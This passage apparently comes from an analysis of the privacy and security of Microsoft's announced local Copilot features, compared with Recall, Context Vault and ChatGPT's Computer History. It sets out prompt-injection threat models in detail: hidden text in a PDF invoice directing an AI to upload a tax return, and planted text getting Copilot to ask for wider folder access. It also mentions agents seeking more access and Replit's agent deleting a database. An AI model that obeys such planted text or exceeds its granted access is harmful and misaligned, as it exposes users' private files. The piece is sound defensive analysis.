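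Microsoft has responded by promising Intune policies that let companies manage agents centrally. Millward reports that these policies will give administrators more control over how Windows handles an agent's request to create a container. A company could perhaps use them to refuse any container that included its client files. But the policies cover only what runs in MXC, and Microsoft has not said that all of Copilot's work with files will run there. Administrators would still need a simple setting that keeps Copilot out of local files, which Microsoft has time to provide before it releases the features.

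Many smaller companies have nobody who could write such policies. Peter Rodenhauser, president of Corsica Technologies, an IT services company and Microsoft partner, told Millward that mid-sized organisations rely heavily on companies like his to learn what AI tools can do and "how to not get too far out over your skis". He was talking about AI tools in general and did not criticise Copilot. Corsica helps customers introduce AI, so it has a commercial reason to recommend careful use over no use.

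### Security specialists and the layoffs joke

By early December, a joke about Copilot exposing data had become popular. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts nevertheless consider the risk real. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but the experts warn that this can be a great deal. If someone has shared a layoff list or salary spreadsheet too widely, Copilot can reveal it.

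The experts were warning about the workplace version of Copilot, not the October features. If a layoff list were saved only on a personnel manager's laptop, colleagues could not find it by asking their own Copilot. The manager's Copilot could still copy a name from the list into a document that the manager later shares.

Microsoft also plans to let workplace administrators keep sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers, according to WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Cowork is the part of Copilot that takes on whole jobs. The control will work on items that a company's systems have already classified as sensitive, even if nobody has given them a label such as "Confidential", which is useful because busy people forget to label things.

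The control would not catch everything, since a list of layoffs may look like any other list of names. It is also unclear whether it will cover files stored only on a PC. Microsoft expects to release both the preview and the finished version in January 2027, which would leave customers little time to test it.

In 2025, Microsoft warned about prompt injection in connection with Copilot Actions, as Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* reported. In October 2026, Microsoft acknowledged in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that agents working across files, networks and applications "can introduce new security risks". It also wrote that customers could feel they had only two choices, one of which was to give agents unrestricted access and hope for the best.

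At least one security publication introduced the plan in neutral terms rather than as a threat. *Hybrid Intelligence — новая схема Windows 11* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, described it as AI that will learn to carry out whole chains of actions. These chains make an agent useful, but they also create more steps that a planted instruction could interfere with.

Millward thinks users are probably worried about agents giving themselves more access, after several publicly disclosed "rogue agent hacks". Microsoft says the agent cannot change its MXC policy. This is a good answer to that fear, but an agent may still be able to ask for more access. Millward reports that agents that lack permission for a task will be able to explain this, ask the user or an administrator for help where this is supported, or choose a safe alternative.

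The explanation will help honest users. Someone who sees only that a task has failed may blame the sandbox and look for a way to turn it off. But an attacker could exploit the explanation too. Suppose a PDF in the Downloads folder contains hidden text telling Copilot that it needs access to Documents to finish sorting. Copilot passes on the request, which sounds reasonable and comes from an assistant the user trusts. If the user agrees, the attacker has got past the container without finding a flaw in it.

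Windows could make it harder for a malicious document to trick users into giving Copilot access to private files. It could write the permission request itself, in fixed wording, and show which document Copilot was reading when it asked for access. A user who had only wanted to tidy their Downloads folder might then wonder why a stranger's invoice had led to a request for their private files.

### Consent and trust in Microsoft

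Anderson (2026) writes in *Microsoft's AI Laptop Chip Is Finally Getting Something To Do* that Copilot can look at users' files and recent activity, "but only if you say yes". The French headline says Copilot acts "freely" under the same plan, which is an exaggeration, since the French article's summary mentions isolated containers and strict permissions. But Anderson does not explain how much access a yes gives Copilot or for how long. It could cover a single report for ten minutes or every document on the PC until the user remembers to withdraw it.

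Microsoft's best reply is its existing PC insights feature, which requests the user's permission before reading anything. Microsoft also plans to connect Copilot to Windows Search in some countries later in 2026, and Millward reports that this will be opt-in. Microsoft therefore seems to have accepted that people should have to turn such features on, but it has not committed to asking permission again for each task.

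Better permission prompts would not satisfy some critics, because they don't trust Microsoft. OSnews asked why the company would "utterly destroy what little reputation and goodwill Windows has left". The remark was an outburst about AI in File Explorer rather than a security analysis. But trust does affect how useful a permission setting is, because a user who says no has to believe that Microsoft will respect the answer and that a later update won't change it.

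Microsoft has published MXC's source code, so outsiders can look for flaws in the sandbox. They cannot inspect the Copilot app or Microsoft's servers in the same way, and that is where Copilot decides which files it needs and what to do with their text.

Microsoft also has business reasons for the plan. The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple’s Breakout Hit* describes the new PCs as a response to Apple's Mac Mini, a small desktop that became popular with AI developers because it can run models locally. Microsoft said that running AI on PCs would reduce customers' costs. These motives don't make its privacy promises false, since a model on the PC can both save money and keep a document private. But competition with Apple gives Microsoft a reason to hurry, perhaps before the controls for administrators are ready.

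It is unclear whether data protection regulators or privacy groups have taken a position on the October features. EU regulators could examine the features before release. EU law requires companies to assess the risks before using personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. If the rule applies to Copilot's access to local files, Microsoft would have to describe that access in much more detail than it has in public.

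### Support for local AI

Some commentators were enthusiastic. On the day of the announcement, Anderson (2026), in *Local AI Is Microsoft's Smartest Move in Years*, wrote that Microsoft was "making a serious case for AI that lives on your machine". Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, was pleased for a reason that has little to do with privacy: Microsoft was developing these PCs again "after a period of stagnation".

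The technology blogger Rob Quickenden made the privacy argument in more detail in *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence* (2026). Quickenden points out that organisations have worried for years about regulatory compliance and data sovereignty, meaning which country's laws apply to their data. If a PC summarises a private document itself, the text does not have to leave the building. Quickenden also expects IT departments to be able to manage which work goes to the cloud.

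Processing files on the PC is an advantage over sending everything to a server. A law firm whose clients forbid cloud AI could let its lawyers use Copilot to summarise contracts on their laptops, provided the firm could stop it from ever sending the text off the device.

Quickenden writes that Copilot will be able to hand work to models on the device "when cost or privacy matter more". If so, Copilot will consider privacy when it chooses a model. According to Microsoft's description, GitHub Copilot's HydraFusion system does not. It is unclear from Quickenden's phrase who decides when privacy matters more. If Copilot decides, it may have to read a letter to find out that it is about a divorce, which the user already knows.

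At the October event, Microsoft ran a coding model with 137 billion parameters on a PC in airplane mode, which showed convincingly that the model did not need the cloud. But the demonstration could not show what Copilot sends when the PC is online, which is how most people will use it. The model would also need about 51 GB of memory at 3 bits per parameter, far more than the cheapest Copilot+ PCs have.

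### Praise for the containers and who gains from them

Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave MXC its strongest praise, calling the architecture "the foundation of the next generation of IT as we know it" on stage with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Nvidia will sell more RTX Spark chips if companies feel safe running agents on PCs, so his praise is not independent evidence that MXC works. He may well be right, though, that businesses will not accept agents without containment.

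The list of companies adopting MXC is somewhat better evidence. Millward reports that OpenClaw, Replit and OpenAI's coding agent Codex already support it, and that Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude Code are among those expected to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Microsoft but also have reasons to stay on good terms with it, since Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025. The companies' engineers presumably found MXC useful, but it is also free and saves them from building a sandbox for each operating system, so their adoption of it can't replace a security test.

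Replit's support is interesting because its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025. But that database was in the cloud, and a container on a PC cannot limit what a signed-in agent does there.

### The File Explorer menu in October

On 20 October, Rockweew (2026) reported in *Microsoft recua e remove 8 ações do Copilot do Explorador de Arquivos* that Microsoft was backing down and removing eight Copilot actions from File Explorer after "Microslop" criticism. "Microslop" combines "Microsoft" with "slop", a word for poor-quality material made by AI. The report could give the impression that Microsoft had listened to people who did not want Copilot near their files.

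Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) explains that Microsoft was replacing the Copilot actions in File Explorer with a single command, Ask Copilot. The actions appeared when a user right-clicked a file stored in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, and included summarising a document, turning it into a list of frequently asked questions and comparing several files.

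The menu became shorter, but Copilot is still connected to the files, and a user can open Ask Copilot and type a request for a summary. The files were already in Microsoft's cloud, so the change had no bearing on whether Copilot should read documents stored only on a PC.

The angry replies were also about a Microsoft executive's remarks on AI in design work. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* reports that the executive had said that AI "has already helped our design team accelerate significantly" and that designers were even contributing to code fixes. These remarks provoked the "Microslop" outbursts TechRadar describes. Rockweew may have been thinking of older complaints, but TechRadar treats the smaller menu and the anger as separate stories that happened to coincide.

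People were objecting to how Microsoft makes Windows, and perhaps to what they saw as its declining quality. AI-written code can become a security problem if it contains more mistakes or if nobody checks it properly, but the replies are not evidence of either. They were also not about Copilot reading private files. Most of these critics seem to have been objecting to AI in general.

### The troubleshooting demonstration in November

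In November, Microsoft released a video of Copilot diagnosing a fault on a Windows 11 PC. In *'Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?'*, Allan (2026) called the video a first glimpse of "local PC diagnostics" and reported that "the haters are out in force". Allan thought it was good that Microsoft would limit the feature to Copilot+ PCs.

Allan also uses the words "haters" and "cynics", which suggest that many of the replies expressed general hostility to Copilot. But these are a journalist's labels, and some of the people who replied may have had specific worries about security.

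There is good reason to be careful with this feature, because an agent may try to fix a problem that isn't on the PC. When Outlook.com stops working, the cause may be the browser, the internet connection or a failure on Microsoft's servers. If the servers are down, a person would probably wait an hour and try again. An agent told to fix the problem might reset the network settings or delete the browser's saved data, leaving the user with a second problem when Outlook.com comes back.

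Microsoft already warns that PC insights "may not always provide complete or accurate information", and that feature only answers questions.

Microsoft's main answer to fears of unwanted actions, such as Copilot reorganising a folder against the user's wishes, is to have Copilot ask permission first. TecStudio's *Copilot do Windows 11 vai organizar arquivos locais após autorização do usuário* (2026) reported on 20 November that Microsoft had demonstrated Copilot organising local files, and that it would be able to rename and move them once the user had authorised it.

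Copilot could still make mistakes in a folder the user did want tidied. A spreadsheet that takes figures from another file finds that file by its name and location. If Copilot changes the file's name from "sales_v3_FINAL" to something neater, the spreadsheet may stop updating, and its owner may not notice until the figures are out of date. A sandbox would not help, because its policy would have to let Copilot rename files to do the job. A preview of the proposed names would be more useful than another request for permission.

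## How the Copilot features compare with Recall

Recall keeps a record of what has been on the screen, while Copilot's new features are meant to read files for a particular task and then act on them. Recall has been generally available since April 2025, so outsiders have had time to test it. The Copilot features had been announced but not released by early December 2026, and Microsoft had not answered several basic questions about them. The table marks the missing answers "not published".

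| | Recall, as shipped | Copilot's local features, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Regular snapshots of the screen and the text in them | Files and recent activity. Not published: what "recent activity" covers |
| Where it keeps the data | Encrypted on the PC | The files stay where they are. Not published: where Copilot keeps activity data and copied text |
| What leaves the PC | No snapshots, unless the user shares one | Text for tasks that need a cloud model. Not published: which text, and whether Copilot warns the user first |
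| Default setting | Off | Copilot needs permission. Not published: how much one permission covers and how long it lasts |
| Who can read the data | The user, after signing in with Windows Hello; malware in the user's account after that, according to Hagenah | Copilot, and Microsoft's servers for cloud tasks. Not published: who can read any stored activity data |
| What an attacker needs | A program running in the user's account, or access to the PC and the user's PIN | Probably just a document that Copilot reads. Not published: any security test of these features |
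| Whether it can act | No | Yes; it can organise files, troubleshoot faults and write code |
| How the user undoes harm | Deletes snapshots, but cannot get back stolen copies | Not published: any way to reverse what Copilot did |

Recall is less of a concern than the Copilot features for people who mainly want to keep their data away from Microsoft. It doesn't send Microsoft any snapshots, though it does send some diagnostic data, depending on the user's privacy settings.

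The two systems also expose different data. Recall has no copy of a tax return that the user last opened years ago, but Copilot could read it if the user had given it access to Documents. Recall may have a screenshot of a chat message that someone deleted a minute after writing it, even if the message was never saved in a file.

### Malicious software in the user's account

If a user installs a free video converter that contains an infostealer, the malware runs with that user's rights. It can copy the Documents folder and the browser's cookies within minutes, whether or not the user uses Recall or Copilot.

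If Ben uses Recall, the malware also finds an encrypted archive. It can't read copies of the files on another computer, because the keys depend on the PC's security chip and Ben's sign-in. But on Thursday Ben opens Recall to look for a receipt and signs in with a face scan. If the malware uses Hagenah's technique, it can now take everything in the archive, which may go back about three months.

A smaller leak can also occur when Ben shares a snapshot. According to a Microsoft support page, Recall then creates a temporary file in his user profile and deletes it after the transfer. Malware in his account could probably copy that file if it was monitoring the folder.

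Leaving Recall off is the surest protection, because then there is no archive to steal. If Ben wants to use it, he can keep snapshots for a shorter time and exclude his messaging apps. Windows Hello delays most of the theft until he next opens Recall, so his antivirus software has a few more days to find the malware.

Copilot's local features would give the same malware much less than Recall would, because the malware can already read Ben's files without Copilot. MXC doesn't prevent this, since it restricts the agent and not other programs. The malware might type a request into the Copilot window to search an email account that Ben has connected. That would save the thief some work, but the thief can often get into the same account with stolen browser cookies. Using Copilot could also confuse an investigation, because the records might show only that Copilot had opened the emails.

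That would change if Copilot kept a detailed log of Ben's activity, which would give the malware an archive to steal, as Recall does.

### A document with hidden instructions

Now suppose Ben's PC has no malware, but a stranger emails him an invoice as a PDF. The PDF contains white text on a white background that instructs any AI system reading it to find Ben's tax return and upload it to a website.

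If only Recall is running, the instructions hidden in the invoice have no effect. When Ben opens the invoice, Recall takes a picture of the screen and runs text recognition on it, but white letters on white paper are invisible in the picture. Even if the instructions were in large black type, Recall would only add them to its search index, because it has no tools for carrying them out. They could do harm later if Ben gave the snapshot to an AI agent, in which case he would be relying on the agent's safeguards.

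Opening the invoice in an ordinary PDF reader is also harmless if Copilot never reads it. The new features make Copilot more likely to read it. If Ben opens the invoice on Monday, it may appear in his recent activity. On Tuesday he asks Copilot to help with his accounts, and Copilot reads the invoice because it looks relevant. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores the text's colour, so the model receives the hidden instructions along with the amount due.

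Ben's permission doesn't stop the attack, because he gave it for a reasonable task. The model may well ignore the instructions, as the best models nearly always did in Anthropic's desktop tests, though a small model on the PC might be more likely to follow them. If the model does follow them, the outcome depends on what Copilot can access. A container that exposed only the accounts folder and blocked the network would prevent Copilot from reading the tax return or uploading it. Microsoft has not said that Copilot will read files in such a container.

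Most safeguards help in only one of the two scenarios:

| Safeguard | Malware in Ben's account | Hidden instructions in the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Recall off | No archive to steal | No difference |
| Leaving Copilot's local features off | Little difference, unless Copilot keeps an activity log | Copilot does not read the invoice by itself |
| Recall's encryption and Windows Hello | Delay most of the theft until Ben opens Recall | No difference |
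| Keeping fewer snapshots | Less to steal | No difference |
| Folder and network limits on the agent | No difference | Can block both the search and the upload |
| A model that resists injection | No difference | Stops most attempts |
| Approval before each upload | No difference, because malware doesn't ask | Helps if Ben reads the request |
| Antivirus software | May detect the malware | May detect a known attack |
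| Backups | Restore deleted files, but not privacy | Restore deleted files, but not privacy |

The pattern follows from what each attacker could do without the feature. Malware in Ben's account can already read, send and delete his files, so an agent adds little. Recall would let it see what was on his screen last month, which it otherwise couldn't. Whoever wrote the invoice has no access to Ben's PC. An agent that follows the hidden text gives them some of his access, which Recall cannot do. They can also send the same invoice to many people, whereas a thief who wants Recall data must first get a program onto each PC.

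This division would no longer hold if Microsoft let Copilot search Recall. The invoice's author could then include instructions that make Copilot search three months of snapshots, and would get Recall's data without installing malware. Microsoft has not announced such a connection, but it would be tempting to build because Recall already contains the context an assistant needs.

### The two rollouts

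Outsiders had almost no chance to examine Recall before its planned release. Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products for business customers, writes that Recall "had received little or no external testing" because Microsoft wanted a surprise for launch day. The first Copilot+ PCs went on sale only 29 days after the announcement. After Microsoft postponed Recall, its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) invited volunteers to try the feature in the Dev Channel, which gets early versions of Windows. They could test it for about five months before the general release.

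Microsoft has introduced agents more gradually than it did Recall. Insiders could try Copilot Actions from November 2025, and developers had the MXC preview for four months before its general release. Outsiders could therefore criticise parts of the design early, as Holmwood did in a study of the MXC code.

But testing the parts separately doesn't show how they work together, and the October features add recent activity, local models and a new app. Volunteers also tend to report bugs they notice in normal use, while finding security flaws usually takes a specialist who is looking for them. Hagenah reported his attack on the redesigned Recall in March 2026, long after the Insider test and almost a year after general release.

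Microsoft's approach to consent has changed the most. The company made Recall opt-in only after people objected, but when it first announced the Copilot features, it promised to ask for permission.

It is harder to ask users for clear consent to Copilot, though. With Recall, users choose whether Windows saves snapshots, and Microsoft added a taskbar icon that shows when Recall is saving them and lets users pause it. Consent to Copilot is much vaguer until Microsoft explains what it covers.

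Microsoft has responded faster to some complaints than to others. It changed Recall's default 18 days after announcing the feature, and it began asking for folder consent in the month after Copilot Actions reached Insiders. The redesign of Recall's storage took until late September 2024, and in 2026 Microsoft declined to treat Hagenah's attack as a vulnerability. If this pattern continues, Copilot users have a good chance of getting clearer permission prompts but may wait much longer for stronger separation between programs in the same account. That separation may come eventually, since Foley expects Microsoft's preparations for agents to affect the Windows file system and security model.

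In September 2026, Davuluri told Foley that one of his principles was to build Windows openly and communicate plans more clearly. The announcement a month later was clear about what Copilot would do for people, but much less clear about what it would store and send.

Vivian Voss, writing about Recall's redesign on a personal website, calls the original default and the mostly unencrypted storage a "deliberate decision" by a competent organisation. Voss argues that the redesign rewrote the storage but "did not unmake the first decision". This is unfair as a description of the product, because Microsoft also switched Recall off by default and let people remove it. The criticism is stronger as an argument about trust, because Microsoft's internal reviews approved the first version of Recall, and customers can't check whether the reviews of Copilot are stricter.

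### Context Vault

Few commentators have compared Recall with the October Copilot features in detail. More have compared Recall with two other products from 2026, which also help show whether people object to a design or to Microsoft. One is Context Vault, the app for saving selected material, which Microsoft was testing in October.

Windows Latest found the app, codenamed Project Pantheon, through an unlisted Microsoft Store page. Microsoft had not officially announced it. Users can save web pages, documents, screenshots, pieces of text, audio and video from File Explorer, the Share menu or a browser extension. The app groups this material into collections and lets users ask questions about it in a chat window. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes a rough test version in which some collections had names like "None" or "Null".

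TechRadar calls Context Vault "a lot more limited than Recall". This is true of what it collects, since it stores only what the user adds. A thief might find fifty saved articles and a few receipts in a vault, but could find months of private conversations in a Recall archive.

Context Vault and Recall differ in where data can go. Recall's snapshots stay on the PC unless the user shares them. According to WinFuture, Context Vault uses AI models in the cloud, so it needs no special hardware, and outside tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and the coding program Cursor can connect to it. WinFuture adds that it is unclear how the cloud models would handle personal data. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app for Context Vault, but has confirmed none of them.

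Choosing the material by hand also gives little protection against hidden instructions. If Ben saves a web page for its recipe, he also saves any text hidden on the page. An agent that later uses the vault could read that text and might trust it more than a random web page, because it came from Ben's own collection. In that respect, Context Vault is more like Copilot's memory, which Varonis poisoned, than like Recall.

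Huculak (2026) points out in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that the manual design has a practical drawback, since users have to remember to save anything they may want later. Recall was supposed to help with the things nobody thinks to save. Huculak also found no evidence that Context Vault will replace Recall.

TechRadar described the early reaction as "rather negative", even though Microsoft had dropped the automatic screenshots that people disliked most about Recall. In its headline, TechRadar doubted that the app would win over AI sceptics.

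### Computer History

OpenAI announced Computer History for ChatGPT's Mac app on 13 August 2026. It records what the user does on the computer and turns this into memories and a timeline that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use. The user can ask what they were working on last week or have ChatGPT continue an unfinished task. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* reports that Computer History is optional and off by default for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers.

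It logs events such as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, but does not take screenshots or record sound. In his article, Cale Hunt calls it "its own little keylogger", a term for programs that criminals and suspicious partners use to record what someone types.

Hunt read OpenAI's description and thought it "sounds like the same thing" as Recall. The two have much the same purpose, but their records would differ. If Ben types an angry message to his boss and deletes it before sending, a log of his typing could contain every word, while Recall might take no snapshot in those few seconds. But Recall saves the replies of everyone Ben talks to, and a log of his own clicks and typing would leave most of them out. The log would be more sensitive if it included passwords.

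Computer History resembles Microsoft's October plan more closely than Recall does, because OpenAI connects the record to an agent. Both of Ben's scenarios could therefore apply to it. Malware might steal the timeline if it can reach the file or the account that holds it, and a document with hidden instructions might cause ChatGPT to reveal the timeline's contents. Whether either attack would work depends on safeguards that nobody has yet tested in public.

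Journalists immediately saw Computer History's resemblance to Recall. Hunt asked in a headline whether the backlash would be the same this time or whether OpenAI had "taken the right approach", and WinFuture wrote in a German headline that ChatGPT is "doing a Windows Recall". Hunt has avoided Recall despite the promise that its data stays on the PC, and so had no special reason to be lenient toward a similar product. But two headlines from technology sites don't show what Mac users thought of Computer History, or how many turned it on.

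### Design or distrust

The reactions to Context Vault and Computer History suggest that people distrust Microsoft and also object to automatic recording. People complained about Context Vault even though Microsoft had removed the automatic recording. Computer History comes from a different company, but people were comparing it with Recall within a day.

Neither case isolates the effect of the companies' reputations. Some critics of Context Vault may have objected to its use of the cloud, which is a reasonable concern, and others may dislike AI in general, whoever makes it. OpenAI offered Computer History as an option in an app that people had chosen to install, while Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default in an operating system that many people have to use for work. This could explain some of the difference in tone.

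A survey could separate the two causes better than headlines can. Researchers could describe the same feature to two groups, tell one that Microsoft makes it and the other that Apple does, and compare how many people in each group would turn it on. They could then repeat the survey with automatic and manual versions of the feature.

The difference between objecting to the design and distrusting Microsoft matters for Copilot because the October features access files automatically and come from Microsoft. Microsoft can address objections to the design with narrower permissions and an undo function. New settings do little to reduce distrust, but independent tests of what Copilot reads and sends might help.

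### Apple and file access for agents

Apple reportedly changed its own rules shortly before Microsoft's event. Auton AI News, which published Chen's article, ran the headline "Apple Fortifies macOS Full Disk Access Against AI Agents" on 4 October 2026. It is unclear exactly what Apple changed or whether Mac users had the change by then.

Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that lets an app read nearly everything in the user's account, including data from Apple's Mail and Messages apps. Without it, an app normally has to ask separately for access to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. An agent can bypass these requests by accident if a programmer starts it from Terminal, the Mac's command-line window, and gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago for some other purpose. The agent can then use the same permission.

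Windows gives ordinary desktop programs access to these folders without asking. The December 2025 consent rule covers only agents with their own accounts, and a single choice applies to all six folders. macOS gives people finer control over folder access, although Microsoft calls Windows "the most secure platform for agents" in *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*. MXC may be stronger than Apple's permissions when a developer uses it well, because it can also restrict network access. A fair comparison would require testing the same agent with the same malicious documents on both systems.

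Microsoft may be moving towards Apple's approach. According to Huculak (2026), in *Windows 11 gets a more customizable Start menu and better privacy controls*, it was testing privacy permissions for individual desktop apps in late October. If these permissions cover personal folders, they could help with malware as well as agents. Ben's video converter would need his permission to read his Documents folder, and the request might make him suspicious. More sophisticated malware could still try to insert its code into a program that already had permission, as Hagenah's tool did with Recall.
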